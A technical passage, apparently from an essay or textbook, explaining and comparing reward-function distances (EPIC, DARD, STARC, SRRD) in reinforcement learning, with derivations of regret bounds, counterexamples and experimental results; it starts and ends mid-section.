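|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
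| 2 → 1 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before canonicalisation, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of 0.38. Under *R*, the average reward for leaving either state is 0.5. Under *R*′, it is 5 for state 1 and −5 for state 2, and the overall average is 0. For the move from 1 to 2, the formula gives 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5 under *R* and 10 − 4.5 − 5 − 0 = 0.5 under *R*′. The canonicalised rewards also match in the other rows, so the EPIC distance is 0.

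The cancellation works for any state and action distributions, but the canonical rewards depend on which distributions we choose. Gleave and colleagues recommend spreading the probability widely, because a single reward affects the correction more when its states and action are more probable. With 100 equally likely states and 4 equally likely actions, changing one reward by 1 changes the correction by at most about 0.0025.

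Choosing among the three answers *a*, *b* and *c* takes only one step, so canonicalising just subtracts a constant. The EPIC distances from the true utilities are therefore the same as the Pearson distances from before, 0.09 for Model 1 and 0.82 for Model 2.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for a wrong reward instead of the best policy for the true reward *R*, then

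regret ≤ 16*K*‖*R*‖*D* / (1 − γ),

where *D* is the EPIC distance between the two rewards and ‖*R*‖ is the size of the true reward, measured as the square root of its average square over the coverage distribution. *K* measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do. If one of them makes some transition with probability 1 at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 1/8, then *K* must be at least 8.

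The constant 16 is the product of 2, 2 and 4. The first 2 comes from the Pearson distance, which is half the distance between the two canonical rewards after we scale them to unit length, so the average gap between these rewards is at most 2*D*. Along either policy, the average gap can be *K* times larger, and adding up the discounted steps multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ). The loss can then double, because the wrong reward may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the other one, each by this much. Returning to the original scale multiplies the loss by at most 4‖*R*‖, because the canonical reward has four terms, none larger than ‖*R*‖.

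The bound holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the coverage distribution includes every transition the two policies make. Skalse and colleagues extend the result, with a different constant, from optimal policies to any policy change that doesn't lower the value under the wrong reward, so it also covers training that stops early.

But the bound is very loose. Suppose the agent in the two-state world can stay or switch. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of state, action and next state, each with probability 1/8 under uniform coverage. The best policy goes to state 2 and stays there, so *K* is 8. With ‖*R*‖ = 0.71, the bound is about 905*D*. No policy can lose more than 10, the value of earning 1 at every step, so the bound is informative only if *D* is below 0.011.

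Under uniform coverage, *K* can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a maze with 100 squares and 4 moves, that is 40,000. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 64 million times *D*, but no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only when *D* is below about three millionths.

Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving out transitions that never happen, which would make *K* smaller. However, their proof requires the canonical rewards to average zero over the coverage distribution. This is certain only if the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions as the canonicalisation. Skalse and colleagues note that some of the theoretical results fail without this condition. But independent draws inevitably include impossible moves, such as jumping from one corner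 of the maze to another.

For continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues replace *K* with a measure of how far the policies' transitions are from the covered ones, and assume the reward never changes too steeply. Without this assumption, a reward could take any value on a thin set of transitions that the best policy uses but random sampling never hits.

### Tests against simpler distances and trained policies

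Gleave and colleagues had no established distances to compare against, so they devised two. Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. It is easy to compute, but shaping changes it when episodes can start in different states. In the two-state world, for example, the shaping lowers the return of every episode that starts in state 2 by 10 and doesn't change the others. The second distance, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), uses gradient descent to search the shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the one closest to the other reward. The search may stop early, and the distance isn't always symmetric.

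The first test used a point that accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. Gleave and colleagues wrote several rewards for it, including a plain reward for being near the middle and a shaped version of it. EPIC gave this equivalent pair a distance of less than 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC 0.56. For 25 comparisons, EPIC took just under two hours, NPEC took over eight, and training policies would have taken about four. A rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

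ERC did better than EPIC in one case, a simulated hopping robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards, between any reward for running and any reward for backflips. ERC gave a smaller distance when both rewards were for moving in the same direction.

The main test used a maze in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from artificial data: one from reward labels, one from preferences between short paths, and two from an expert's demonstrations. They added a fifth, Mirage, to try to make the distances fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near a spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They measured distances under three coverage distributions, from a policy that moves at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They also trained new policies on each reward,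 both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured the policies' true return.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
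| Demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separates the good from the bad among the four learned rewards under all three coverage distributions, and the separation still holds in the changed maze. Under EPIC, the states-only reward is always 5 to 8 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward is. When coverage changes from the random policy to the expert, this ratio falls from 22 to 1.5 for ERC and from 96 to 2 for NPEC. However, EPIC doesn't predict the small differences. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward earned more true reward than policies trained on the true reward.

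When coverage comes from the random or expert policy, Mirage measures closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, because these policies rarely or never visit the spot where it gives too much reward. Yet a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as the worst of the policies trained on the other rewards. The mixture policy gets around the wall and then wanders, so it finds the spot, and the distance rises to 0.397. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including a training run, can only reveal errors on the transitions it visits.

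They also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. When they confined the point to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance of the reward learned from labels rose to 0.705, above the worst demonstration reward's 0.558. They report such a change in ranking under only one of the four distributions, but in their table the two demonstration rewards also swap places under a policy that heads for the wrong corner. Another distribution drew states, actions and next states independently, as the proof of the regret bound requires. The ranking stayed the same, but the distance of the reward learned from labels rose from 0.036 to 0.128.

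That rise fits an objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). A learned reward is only accurate on transitions like those in its training data, but EPIC's canonicalisation pairs each state with random next states, most of which may be impossible to reach in one step. The learned reward's values on those transitions can be close to noise. Gleave and colleagues include them on purpose, since they might become possible in another environment. That is a good reason when the reward is hand-written and has a definite value everywhere, but a weaker one when it is a neural network that has never seen anything similar.

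Five rewards in one maze are also a small sample. Skalse and colleagues generated many small random environments and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between EPIC and regret was 0.778, somewhat lower than for distances that use the transition probabilities. When they kept EPIC's canonicalisation but measured the largest difference between rewards instead of the root-mean-square difference, the correlation fell to 0.052, so removing the shaping isn't enough by itself to make a distance track regret.

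Researchers still use EPIC. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that compute rewards from images had, in every environment, a lower EPIC distance to the true reward after fine-tuning, and agents trained on the fine-tuned models also learned faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests methods in which a language model writes and revises reward code. Later revisions brought less and less improvement, probably because they mainly adjusted the weights in the code and made few large changes to its structure. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this explanation.

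### A small distance with the largest possible regret

Skalse and colleagues object that the bound compares regret with the size of the reward, ‖*R*‖, rather than with the gap between the best and worst achievable values. They call a distance sound if a small distance guarantees small regret relative to this gap, and prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment.

To see why, imagine a machine with two buttons. A fair coin decides the starting state and, after every press, the next state. Two rewards both pay 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The first adds 0.01 for pressing the left button and subtracts 0.01 for pressing the right one, and the second does the reverse. The agent can't influence the coin, so only the 0.01 affects which policy is best, and the best policy under either reward is the worst under the other. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected value of a policy ranges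 from −0.1 to 0.1, so an agent that optimises the wrong reward gets −0.1 instead of 0.1.

Yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.01, because the payments for heads and tails dominate both. These payments are a successor redistribution, since they average zero whichever button the agent presses, but EPIC can't remove them without knowing that the coin is fair. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, but it allows a loss of up to 3.2, which is 16 times the whole range. As we shrink the bonus for the buttons further, the distance approaches zero, but the agent still suffers the maximum possible loss.

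In defence of EPIC, the same two rewards could be used with a different machine, where the left button always gives heads and the right one always gives tails. The best policy under both rewards would then be to keep pressing left, and a distance of 0.01 would describe them fairly. A distance that doesn't depend on the environment must be the same for both machines. For an auditor who doesn't know which machine the agent will use, a small EPIC distance means that the two rewards mostly reward the same things, but not that the agent will have any control over those things.

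### A large distance without any regret

EPIC can also be positive when no environment could produce a loss. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* says it captures only differences that affect optimal behaviour, but Skalse and colleagues give a counterexample. Two rewards are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in state 1. For that action, the first reward gives 1 if the agent stays in state 1 and 0.1 if it moves to state 2, and the second swaps these values.

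Whatever the transition probabilities are, a policy can only affect its value by taking this action in state 1 more or less often. The action's expected reward is positive under both reward functions, unless it never leads to either state, in which case it is zero under both. The two reward functions therefore order all policies identically in every environment. But with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, I calculate an EPIC distance of 0.70 between them, almost the same as for unrelated rewards.

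Skalse and Abate had already noted in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that such pairs exist. These pairs don't conflict with Ng and colleagues' theorem that shaping is the only safe addition, because it concerns terms that are safe to add to every reward function, and this change is safe only for a very unusual one. If another action in state 1 gave a reward of 0.5 under both reward functions, the pair would no longer be equivalent. In an environment where the first action always leads back to state 1, that action would be better than the other under the first reward function and worse under the second. For most practical reward functions, this false alarm seems less worrying than the coin machine, where the regret is large despite the small distance.

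### Why independence rules out a lower bound

Gleave and colleagues accept that a large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee any regret, and argue that no distance could guarantee it in every environment. For example, if the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action, all policies have the same value, so an agent loses nothing by optimising the wrong reward.

As the button machine shows, this argument only works for rewards that depend on the states and not on the action. Those rewards are enough to show why a positive distance should not have to imply some regret in every environment. If it did, "reach the exit" and "stay away from the exit" would be at distance zero, because in some environments the agent has no influence on where it goes, and the distance would be useless for auditing.

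The argument doesn't justify EPIC's failure on the previous counterexample, though. EPIC fails even the weaker requirement that a large distance should imply a large regret in at least one environment, because the two rewards in the counterexample produce no regret in any environment.

Independence from the environment can also achieve only so much for learned rewards. Skalse and Abate show that if successor redistribution or potential shaping of the reward leaves a learning method's data unchanged, the method can't guarantee a reward that stays correct when the transition probabilities change. On the slippery floor from earlier, a reward of 0 for every move has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for a success and −4 for a slip, so the method can't distinguish the two from such data. EPIC does distinguish them, because they would lead to different behaviour on a dry floor. More data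 from the slippery floor won't remove this part of the distance. The developer would need data from other floors, or would have to accept a distance that assumes the floor stays as it is.

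## Using the environment to bound regret from both sides

A developer who knows the environment's dynamics and expects them to stay the same can use a distance that depends on them. One option is DARD, which compares rewards mostly on transitions that could plausibly happen. Another is STARC, which also removes successor redistribution and bounds worst-case regret from above and below.

### Comparing rewards on plausible transitions

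To remove shaping, EPIC averages the reward over random next states, many of which the agent could never reach in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* replaces them with states drawn from a model of the environment. In its Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), the canonical version of a reward *R* is

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*″) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*′, *A*, *S*″)],

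where *A* is a random action, *S*′ is a state that could follow *s*, and *S*″ is a state that could follow *s*′. As in EPIC, the distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonical versions over a coverage distribution.

Shaping with a potential Φ changes the four terms, in order, by

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

γ²Φ(*S*″) − γΦ(*s*′)

Φ(*s*) − γΦ(*S*′)

γΦ(*S*′) − γ²Φ(*S*″)

On average these changes add up to zero, even if the model of the environment is wrong. They cancel only if *S*″ follows *s*′ in the last term too, so that term can contain impossible jumps from *S*′ to *S*″. For example, if the robot in the maze moves one square to the right, *S*′ could be one square to the left of where it started and *S*″ two squares to the right, a jump of three squares. These jumps are still much shorter than EPIC's, which can cross the whole maze.

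The paper tested DARD on a ball that must reach a goal without hitting other bouncing balls, and on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. The table shows each reward's distances from the true reward, measured with coverage from random actions, and the average true return of policies trained on that reward.

| Reward | DARD, balls | EPIC, balls | Return, balls | DARD, arm | EPIC, arm | Return, arm |
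|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible transitions, noise elsewhere | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

With the balls, EPIC puts the reward learned from labels about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, yet policies trained on the learned reward did better than policies trained on the true one. With the arm, EPIC puts the reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although its policies earned only 40% as much. DARD ranks the rewards correctly in both cases, but its distances for the arm, 0.050 and 0.064, are too close to show that one reward led to good policies and the other to bad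 ones.

Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the environment changed most of the distances very little. The exception was the arm with coverage from an expert policy, where the distance of the reward learned from labels fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model exaggerated the arm's movements, so the predicted positions were more often clearly out of reach of the target, where rewards are easier to predict. Errors like this could hide serious differences between rewards. In the paper's example, a driving model never predicts collisions. If the coverage data contain no collisions either, DARD may treat two rewards that disagree only about collisions as equivalent.

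DARD also does badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC, a reward learned from labels had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward under random coverage, compared with an EPIC distance of 0.015. The steps in the maze are so short that subtracting the rewards of nearby transitions leaves mostly noise. Making the steps five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. The arm environment already had lengthened steps and an added bonus for reaching the target for the same reason, so its results come from conditions that suit DARD.

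### What DARD doesn't guarantee

Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD has no proven bound on regret. EPIC's canonical reward differs from the original only by shaping, so it orders policies the same way. The last term of DARD's canonical reward depends on *s* and *s*′ jointly, which a shaping term cannot do, so it is unclear whether DARD's canonical reward orders policies the same way as the original.

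They also give an example in which impossible transitions determine the distance. In an environment with three states, every action leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Two rewards are both zero on these transitions. On all the impossible ones, the first reward is 1 for one of the two actions and the second is 1 for the other. Every policy gets zero return under both rewards, so the distance should be zero. But if we draw *s* and *s*′ independently and uniformly, as Skalse and colleagues do when they define DARD, the distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

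This example is less damaging to DARD as originally used, with a coverage distribution taken from real transitions. Both canonical rewards are zero on all of those transitions, so the Pearson distance is undefined. The underlying objection still holds in environments where different actions lead to different states, because the last term can then include impossible jumps even when the transition being compared is real.

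### How to construct a STARC distance

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. All of them remove exactly the differences that leave the policy ordering unchanged in a given environment, which are shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. The calculation has three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward *R* with a linear function *c*. The canonical reward *c*(*R*) may differ from *R* only by shaping and redistribution, and two rewards must have the same canonical version exactly when they differ only in these ways.
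2. Divide *c*(*R*) by its size, *n*(*c*(*R*)), where *n* is a norm. If *c*(*R*) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with an admissible metric *m*.

A norm is a measure of size, such as Euclidean length (L2), the sum of the absolute values (L1) or the largest absolute value (L∞). A metric *m* is admissible if there are a norm *p* and positive constants ℓ and *u* such that

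ℓ*p*(*x* − *y*) ≤ *m*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *up*(*x* − *y*)

for all *x* and *y*. Euclidean distance is admissible, and so is the angle between two rewards, with a suitable convention for rewards that are zero everywhere.

The most practical canonicalisation is value-adjusted levelling:

*c*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S*′)].

Here *S*′ is the random state that follows *s* and *a*, and *V*(*s*) is the expected return from *s* under a fixed policy π, calculated with the reward *R*. We can choose any π, such as acting at random, as long as we use the same one for every reward.

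Averaging over *S*′ removes redistribution. The other two terms remove shaping, because shaping with Φ lowers *V*(*s*) by Φ(*s*). The result is the amount the agent gains or loses by taking action *a* once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. We can estimate this from samples without knowing the transition probabilities.

In the two-button machine with the fair coin, for example, both rewards give 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and they differ only in which button adds 0.01 and which subtracts 0.01. If π presses buttons at random, *V* is zero in both states and the rewards for heads and tails average to zero. The first canonical reward is 0.01 for left and −0.01 for right, and the second is its negative. Once we scale both to unit length, half the Euclidean distance between them is 1, the maximum.

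On the other machine, where left always gives heads and right always gives tails, the canonical rewards are 1.01 and −1.01 under the first reward and 0.99 and −0.99 under the second. Scaling makes the two pairs identical, so the distance is 0. EPIC gives a distance of 0.01 for both machines.

Another canonicalisation picks the smallest reward that differs from *R* only by shaping and redistribution. The L2 norm always gives exactly one such reward, but L∞ can give several. Minimal rewards give tighter bounds on regret, though Skalse and colleagues found that they took too much computation to use in their experiments. In their proofs, Skalse and Abate scale the minimal L2 rewards to unit length and take half the Euclidean distance between them, which gives a number between 0 and 1. I'll call this the standard STARC distance.

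For the three answers *a*, *b* and *c*, the minimal canonicalisation subtracts the average score, so the standard distance equals the Pearson distance, 0.09 for Model 1 and 0.82 for Model 2. The standard distance also covers indifference, where a reward gives all answers the same score and the Pearson distance is undefined. Canonicalisation sets such a reward to zero everywhere, so its distance is 1/2 from every reward whose scores are not all equal.

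### Sound and complete distances

Let *J*₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward *R*₁, and *J*₂ its value under another reward *R*₂. The range of *R*₁ is the gap between the best and worst achievable values, max *J*₁ − min *J*₁.

A distance *d* is sound if there is a positive constant *U* such that, for all rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with *J*₂(π₂) ≥ *J*₂(π₁),

*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂).

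If a developer moves from one policy to another that is no worse under *R*₂, the loss of true value, as a share of its range, is at most *U* times the distance. This bound also covers such moves when training stops early.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant *L* such that, for all *R*₁ and *R*₂, at least one pair of policies has *J*₂(π₂) ≥ *J*₂(π₁) and

*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≥ *L* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂).

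So a large distance means that some change of policy that looks harmless under *R*₂ would lose a lot. The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies tie under each of them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete for any environment with finitely many states and actions. EPIC is neither, as the earlier counterexamples show.

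In the running example, the worst-case regret over lotteries is 0.19 of the range for Model 1 and 0.99 for Model 2. With three answers, the best possible constants for the standard distance are *L* = 1 and *U* = 4/√3 (about 2.31). A distance of 0.09 therefore guarantees a worst-case regret between 0.09 and 0.21, and a distance of 0.82 guarantees a worst-case regret of at least 0.82.

### Why regret follows the angle

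A policy's occupancy measure, η, lists the discounted frequency with which the policy makes each transition, so the policy's value is *J* = η · *R*. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are the entries of η. Together these points fill a solid shape with flat sides, Ω. For the three answers, Ω is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give *a*, *b* or *c*, and the points in between are lotteries over those answers.

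A reward is a vector in the same space, and a policy's value depends on how far the policy's point lies in the vector's direction. We can split the vector into a part parallel to Ω and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it must consist of shaping and redistribution. Removing it gives the minimal L2 canonicalisation.

Now suppose that the parallel parts of *R*₁ and *R*₂ are at an angle θ of at most 90°. Moving from one policy to another is a step across Ω. If the step doesn't lower the value under *R*₂, it is at most 90° away from *R*₂, and so at most 90° + θ away from *R*₁. The true value can then fall by at most

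(length of *R*₁) × (length of the step) × sin θ,

where the length of *R*₁ is that of its parallel part. No step can be longer than the longest distance across Ω. The range of *R*₁ is its length times the width of Ω in its direction. Dividing one by the other gives

relative regret ≤ sin θ × (longest distance across Ω) / (narrowest width of Ω).

For three answers, the triangle has sides of length √2 and a narrowest width of √1.5, so their ratio is 2/√3, or about 1.15. Model 1 is at an angle of 10.4°, which gives a bound of 0.21. The constant *U* = 4/√3 follows because the standard distance is sin(θ/2) and sin θ is at most twice that distance.

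The lower bound comes from the same geometry. Ω always contains a small ball within the flat space it lies in. We can pick two policies on opposite sides of this ball that tie under *R*₂ but differ as much as possible under *R*₁. Moving from the better to the worse lowers the value under *R*₁ by the length of *R*₁ times the ball's diameter times sin θ, so the unavoidable risk grows as θ increases to 90°.

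The ratio in the upper bound is large when Ω is long in one direction and very narrow in another. Ω has this shape when the agent has much less influence over some transitions than over others, or when some situations rarely occur.

### How unique is the answer?

Skalse and colleagues call their result "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. Their argument is that if *d* and *e* are both sound and complete, the worst-case relative regret is at least *L* times *d* and at most *U* times *e*, so

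*d* ≤ (*U*/*L*)*e*,

where *L* is the constant for *d* and *U* the constant for *e*. The same holds with *d* and *e* exchanged, so the two distances always agree up to constant factors. In a summary of the paper, Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody can improve on STARC without giving up some of its desirable properties.

Two distances that agree up to constant factors are zero for the same pairs, and if one shrinks towards zero, so does the other. But because of those constants, they can still rank the same candidates in opposite orders, which limits how useful the agreement is in practice.

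This already happened with the three answers, where Model 1 was closer to the truth than Model 3 on the 0-to-1 scale but further away on the scale with mean zero and unit length. Both results correspond to valid STARC distances, the first with a policy π that always answers *c*. Only the second puts the models in the same order as their worst-case regrets, which are 0.19 for Model 1 and 0.15 for Model 3.

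The disagreement can be much larger in other environments. Suppose a system answers calls, of which 999 in 1,000 are ordinary and one is an emergency, and its answers don't affect which call comes next. The true reward is 1 for a good answer to an ordinary call and −1 for a bad one, or 100 and −100 in an emergency. One learned reward reverses the signs for all ordinary calls, and another reverses them for all emergencies.

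| Learned reward | Standard distance | Half the L1 distance, weighted by frequency | Loss from its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls reversed | 0.01 | 0.91 | 91% of the range |
| Emergencies reversed | Almost 1 | 0.09 | 9% of the range |

Both distances are STARC distances, and the theorems hold for both. But the standard version gives almost the smallest possible distance to a reward whose best policy loses 91% of the range. The standard version's constant *U* is at least 91 for this environment. The weighted version, which weights each type of call by how often it occurs, matches the losses exactly in this example.

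A developer who reads "sound" as "a distance of 0.01 is safe" could therefore make a serious mistake. Soundness means only that some *U* exists for the environment. The proof gets *U* by multiplying several constants that depend on the environment and the chosen norms, but it doesn't give their size. This is still more than EPIC provides, since no such *U* exists for EPIC in any environment.

The other limit on uniqueness is that regret depends on which specification is true and which one the system optimises, whereas a distance is symmetric. Suppose one specification gives four answers the utilities (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and another gives them (1, 1, 0, 0). If the second is true but the system optimises the first, it may replace the second answer with the third, because the first specification treats them as equal, and lose the whole range of utility. If the first is true but the system optimises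 the second, it can lose at most half the range, for example by giving the second answer instead of the first. A symmetric distance assigns the same number to both cases, so it can't equal worst-case regret in general.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* avoids this restriction by allowing premetrics, which need only be non-negative and give zero between an object and itself. Premetrics seem better when we know which specification is true and want only to predict the loss. But we would lose the triangle inequality, and without it we could not use a stand-in for the true specification.

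### Testing the distances in random environments

The experiment that compared EPIC with regret also covered many other distances. Skalse and colleagues used 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to about five states on average. For each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from the first reward to the second in 16 equal steps. This produced 49,152 comparisons between both close and distant rewards. Without the intermediate steps, nearly all the pairs would have been about as far apart as unrelated rewards.

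The experiments covered 223 pseudometrics, which combined different ways to canonicalise and normalise reward functions and measure the distance between them. All the STARC distances among them used value-adjusted levelling with a random policy.

| Distance | Norm for scaling and measuring | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L2 | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 | 0.782 |
| STARC | L2 | 0.856 |
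| STARC | L1 | 0.873 |

With the same norms, value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations, but the choice of norm mattered about as much. Correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 among the STARC distances, although all of these distances are equivalent under the theorems. DARD reached 0.861, slightly above STARC with L2, when scaled with L1 and measured with L1 weighted by the transition probabilities. A weighted L2 norm, which gives impossible transitions no weight, raised EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823, closing more than half of its gap to STARC with L2.

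The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC distance, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. It used a weighted norm, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that such norms may have a similar effect to removing redistribution, because they give no weight to impossible transitions and little to unlikely ones.

The experiment measures regret by comparing only optimal policies, and it averages the loss from optimising the second reward when the first is true with the loss from the reverse. The theorems use worst-case regret, which can be much larger. In the running example, Model 1 has a regret of 0.1 by the experiment's measure, and Model 2 has a regret of zero because the answer it scores highest is also the user's favourite. Yet relying on Model 2 can lose 0.99 of the range in the worst case. A high correlation therefore shows that STARC is useful for predicting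 what happens after full optimisation, but it doesn't test the theorems' guarantee directly.

The random rewards may also have favoured STARC. Each reward has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 independent entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions affect the policy ordering. STARC removes all 4,000 irrelevant dimensions, while EPIC removes at most 32. Rewards for real tasks usually have more structure, and STARC's advantage might be smaller if they contain less redistribution.

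### When the environment changes or grows

A STARC distance applies to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because a developer who plans to use a reward in a new environment can compute the distance there using only samples from it. This works if the developer can sample from the new environment before deployment.

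If the environment changes after training, a distance of zero in the training environment gives no protection. On the slippery floor, a redistribution that averaged zero had a large effect once the floor dried a little. If we add such a redistribution to one copy of a reward and subtract it from another, the copies are at distance zero on the original floor, but they are almost exact opposites on the drier one if the redistribution is large enough. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. Rewards that a learning method cannot tell apart in training can then be as far apart as the standard distance allows. Changing the discount factor has the same effect through shaping, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

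The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. The proofs use the fact that any two norms on a finite list of numbers agree up to constant factors, which fails for infinite lists. Even for finite lists, these factors can grow with the length of the list. In a list of *n* numbers, the largest can be √*n* times the root-mean-square, so a reward can be nearly right on average but badly wrong on one transition. With infinitely many states, there may be no finite constant *U* unless we also assume that the reward changes gradually.

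Skalse and colleagues leave continuous environments and settings with several agents to future work. If the other agents never change how they act, we can treat them as part of the environment. If they adapt to the agent's policy, the policy's value also depends on their responses and may no longer be a weighted sum over a fixed shape Ω. In continuous environments with a single agent, developers can still estimate a STARC distance by sampling, as Skalse and colleagues did for a simulated robot arm. However, the theorems don't guarantee that a small distance means low regret in these environments.

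## Estimating a reward distance from samples

In a small environment, we can list every transition and compute EPIC, DARD or STARC exactly. In a larger one, we have to estimate them from a sample, and the error in the estimate can be bigger than the difference we want to measure.

### What each distance requires

Every estimate starts with a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution. For EPIC, we draw a second batch of states and actions and evaluate both rewards on transitions to those states, whether or not those transitions are possible. For DARD, the next states come from a transition model, which can be a simulator or a trained network. For STARC with value-adjusted levelling, we need sampled next states for each state and action, and the value function of one fixed policy under each reward.

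With 100 samples in each batch, EPIC takes about 30,000 queries per reward. Each transition needs 100 queries for its start state and 100 for its end state, and the constant term needs 10,000 once. DARD can take a million, because its last term pairs every state that could follow the start of a transition with every state that could follow its end. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* used 100,000 transitions and 64 actions per state in its bouncing-ball tests, so this term alone took about 410 million queries. That many queries are manageable if the reward is a small network, but not if a person has to answer each one.

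### When most transitions are missing

Sometimes we can't query a reward and have only recorded values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* illustrates the problem with a 10 by 10 grid. With 100 starting squares and 100 destinations, there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. A robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, however long it explores. The paper calls this shortage transition sparsity. It can also arise from recording too few episodes.

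When transitions are missing from the sample, some shaping remains in the canonical reward. EPIC removes a square's potential by subtracting the average reward for leaving that square. The usual estimate adds up the rewards for all 100 destinations and divides by 100. If only four destinations have a recorded reward and the rest count as zero, the average contains only 4% of the potential, so a potential of 10 leaves 9.6 in the canonical reward.

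The paper measures this effect in a world with eight states, where every transition has a reward of 1 plus random shaping. The canonical reward should be 0 regardless of the shaping. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's estimate for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Dividing by the number of recorded transitions instead usually helps. On the grid, this removes the potentials of the two squares in the transition, but each average adds the potentials of the neighbouring squares. These extra potentials don't affect the correlation when the data is complete, because they are the same for every transition, but they vary from square to square when the data is sparse.

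### SRRD

The same paper proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds terms to cancel the neighbours' potentials. The canonical reward is

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*₁) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*₂) − γ*R*(*S*₃, *A*, *S*₄)
+ γ²*R*(*S*₁, *A*, *S*₅) − γ*R*(*S*₂, *A*, *S*₆) + γ*R*(*S*₃, *A*, *S*₆) − γ²*R*(*S*₄, *A*, *S*₅)].

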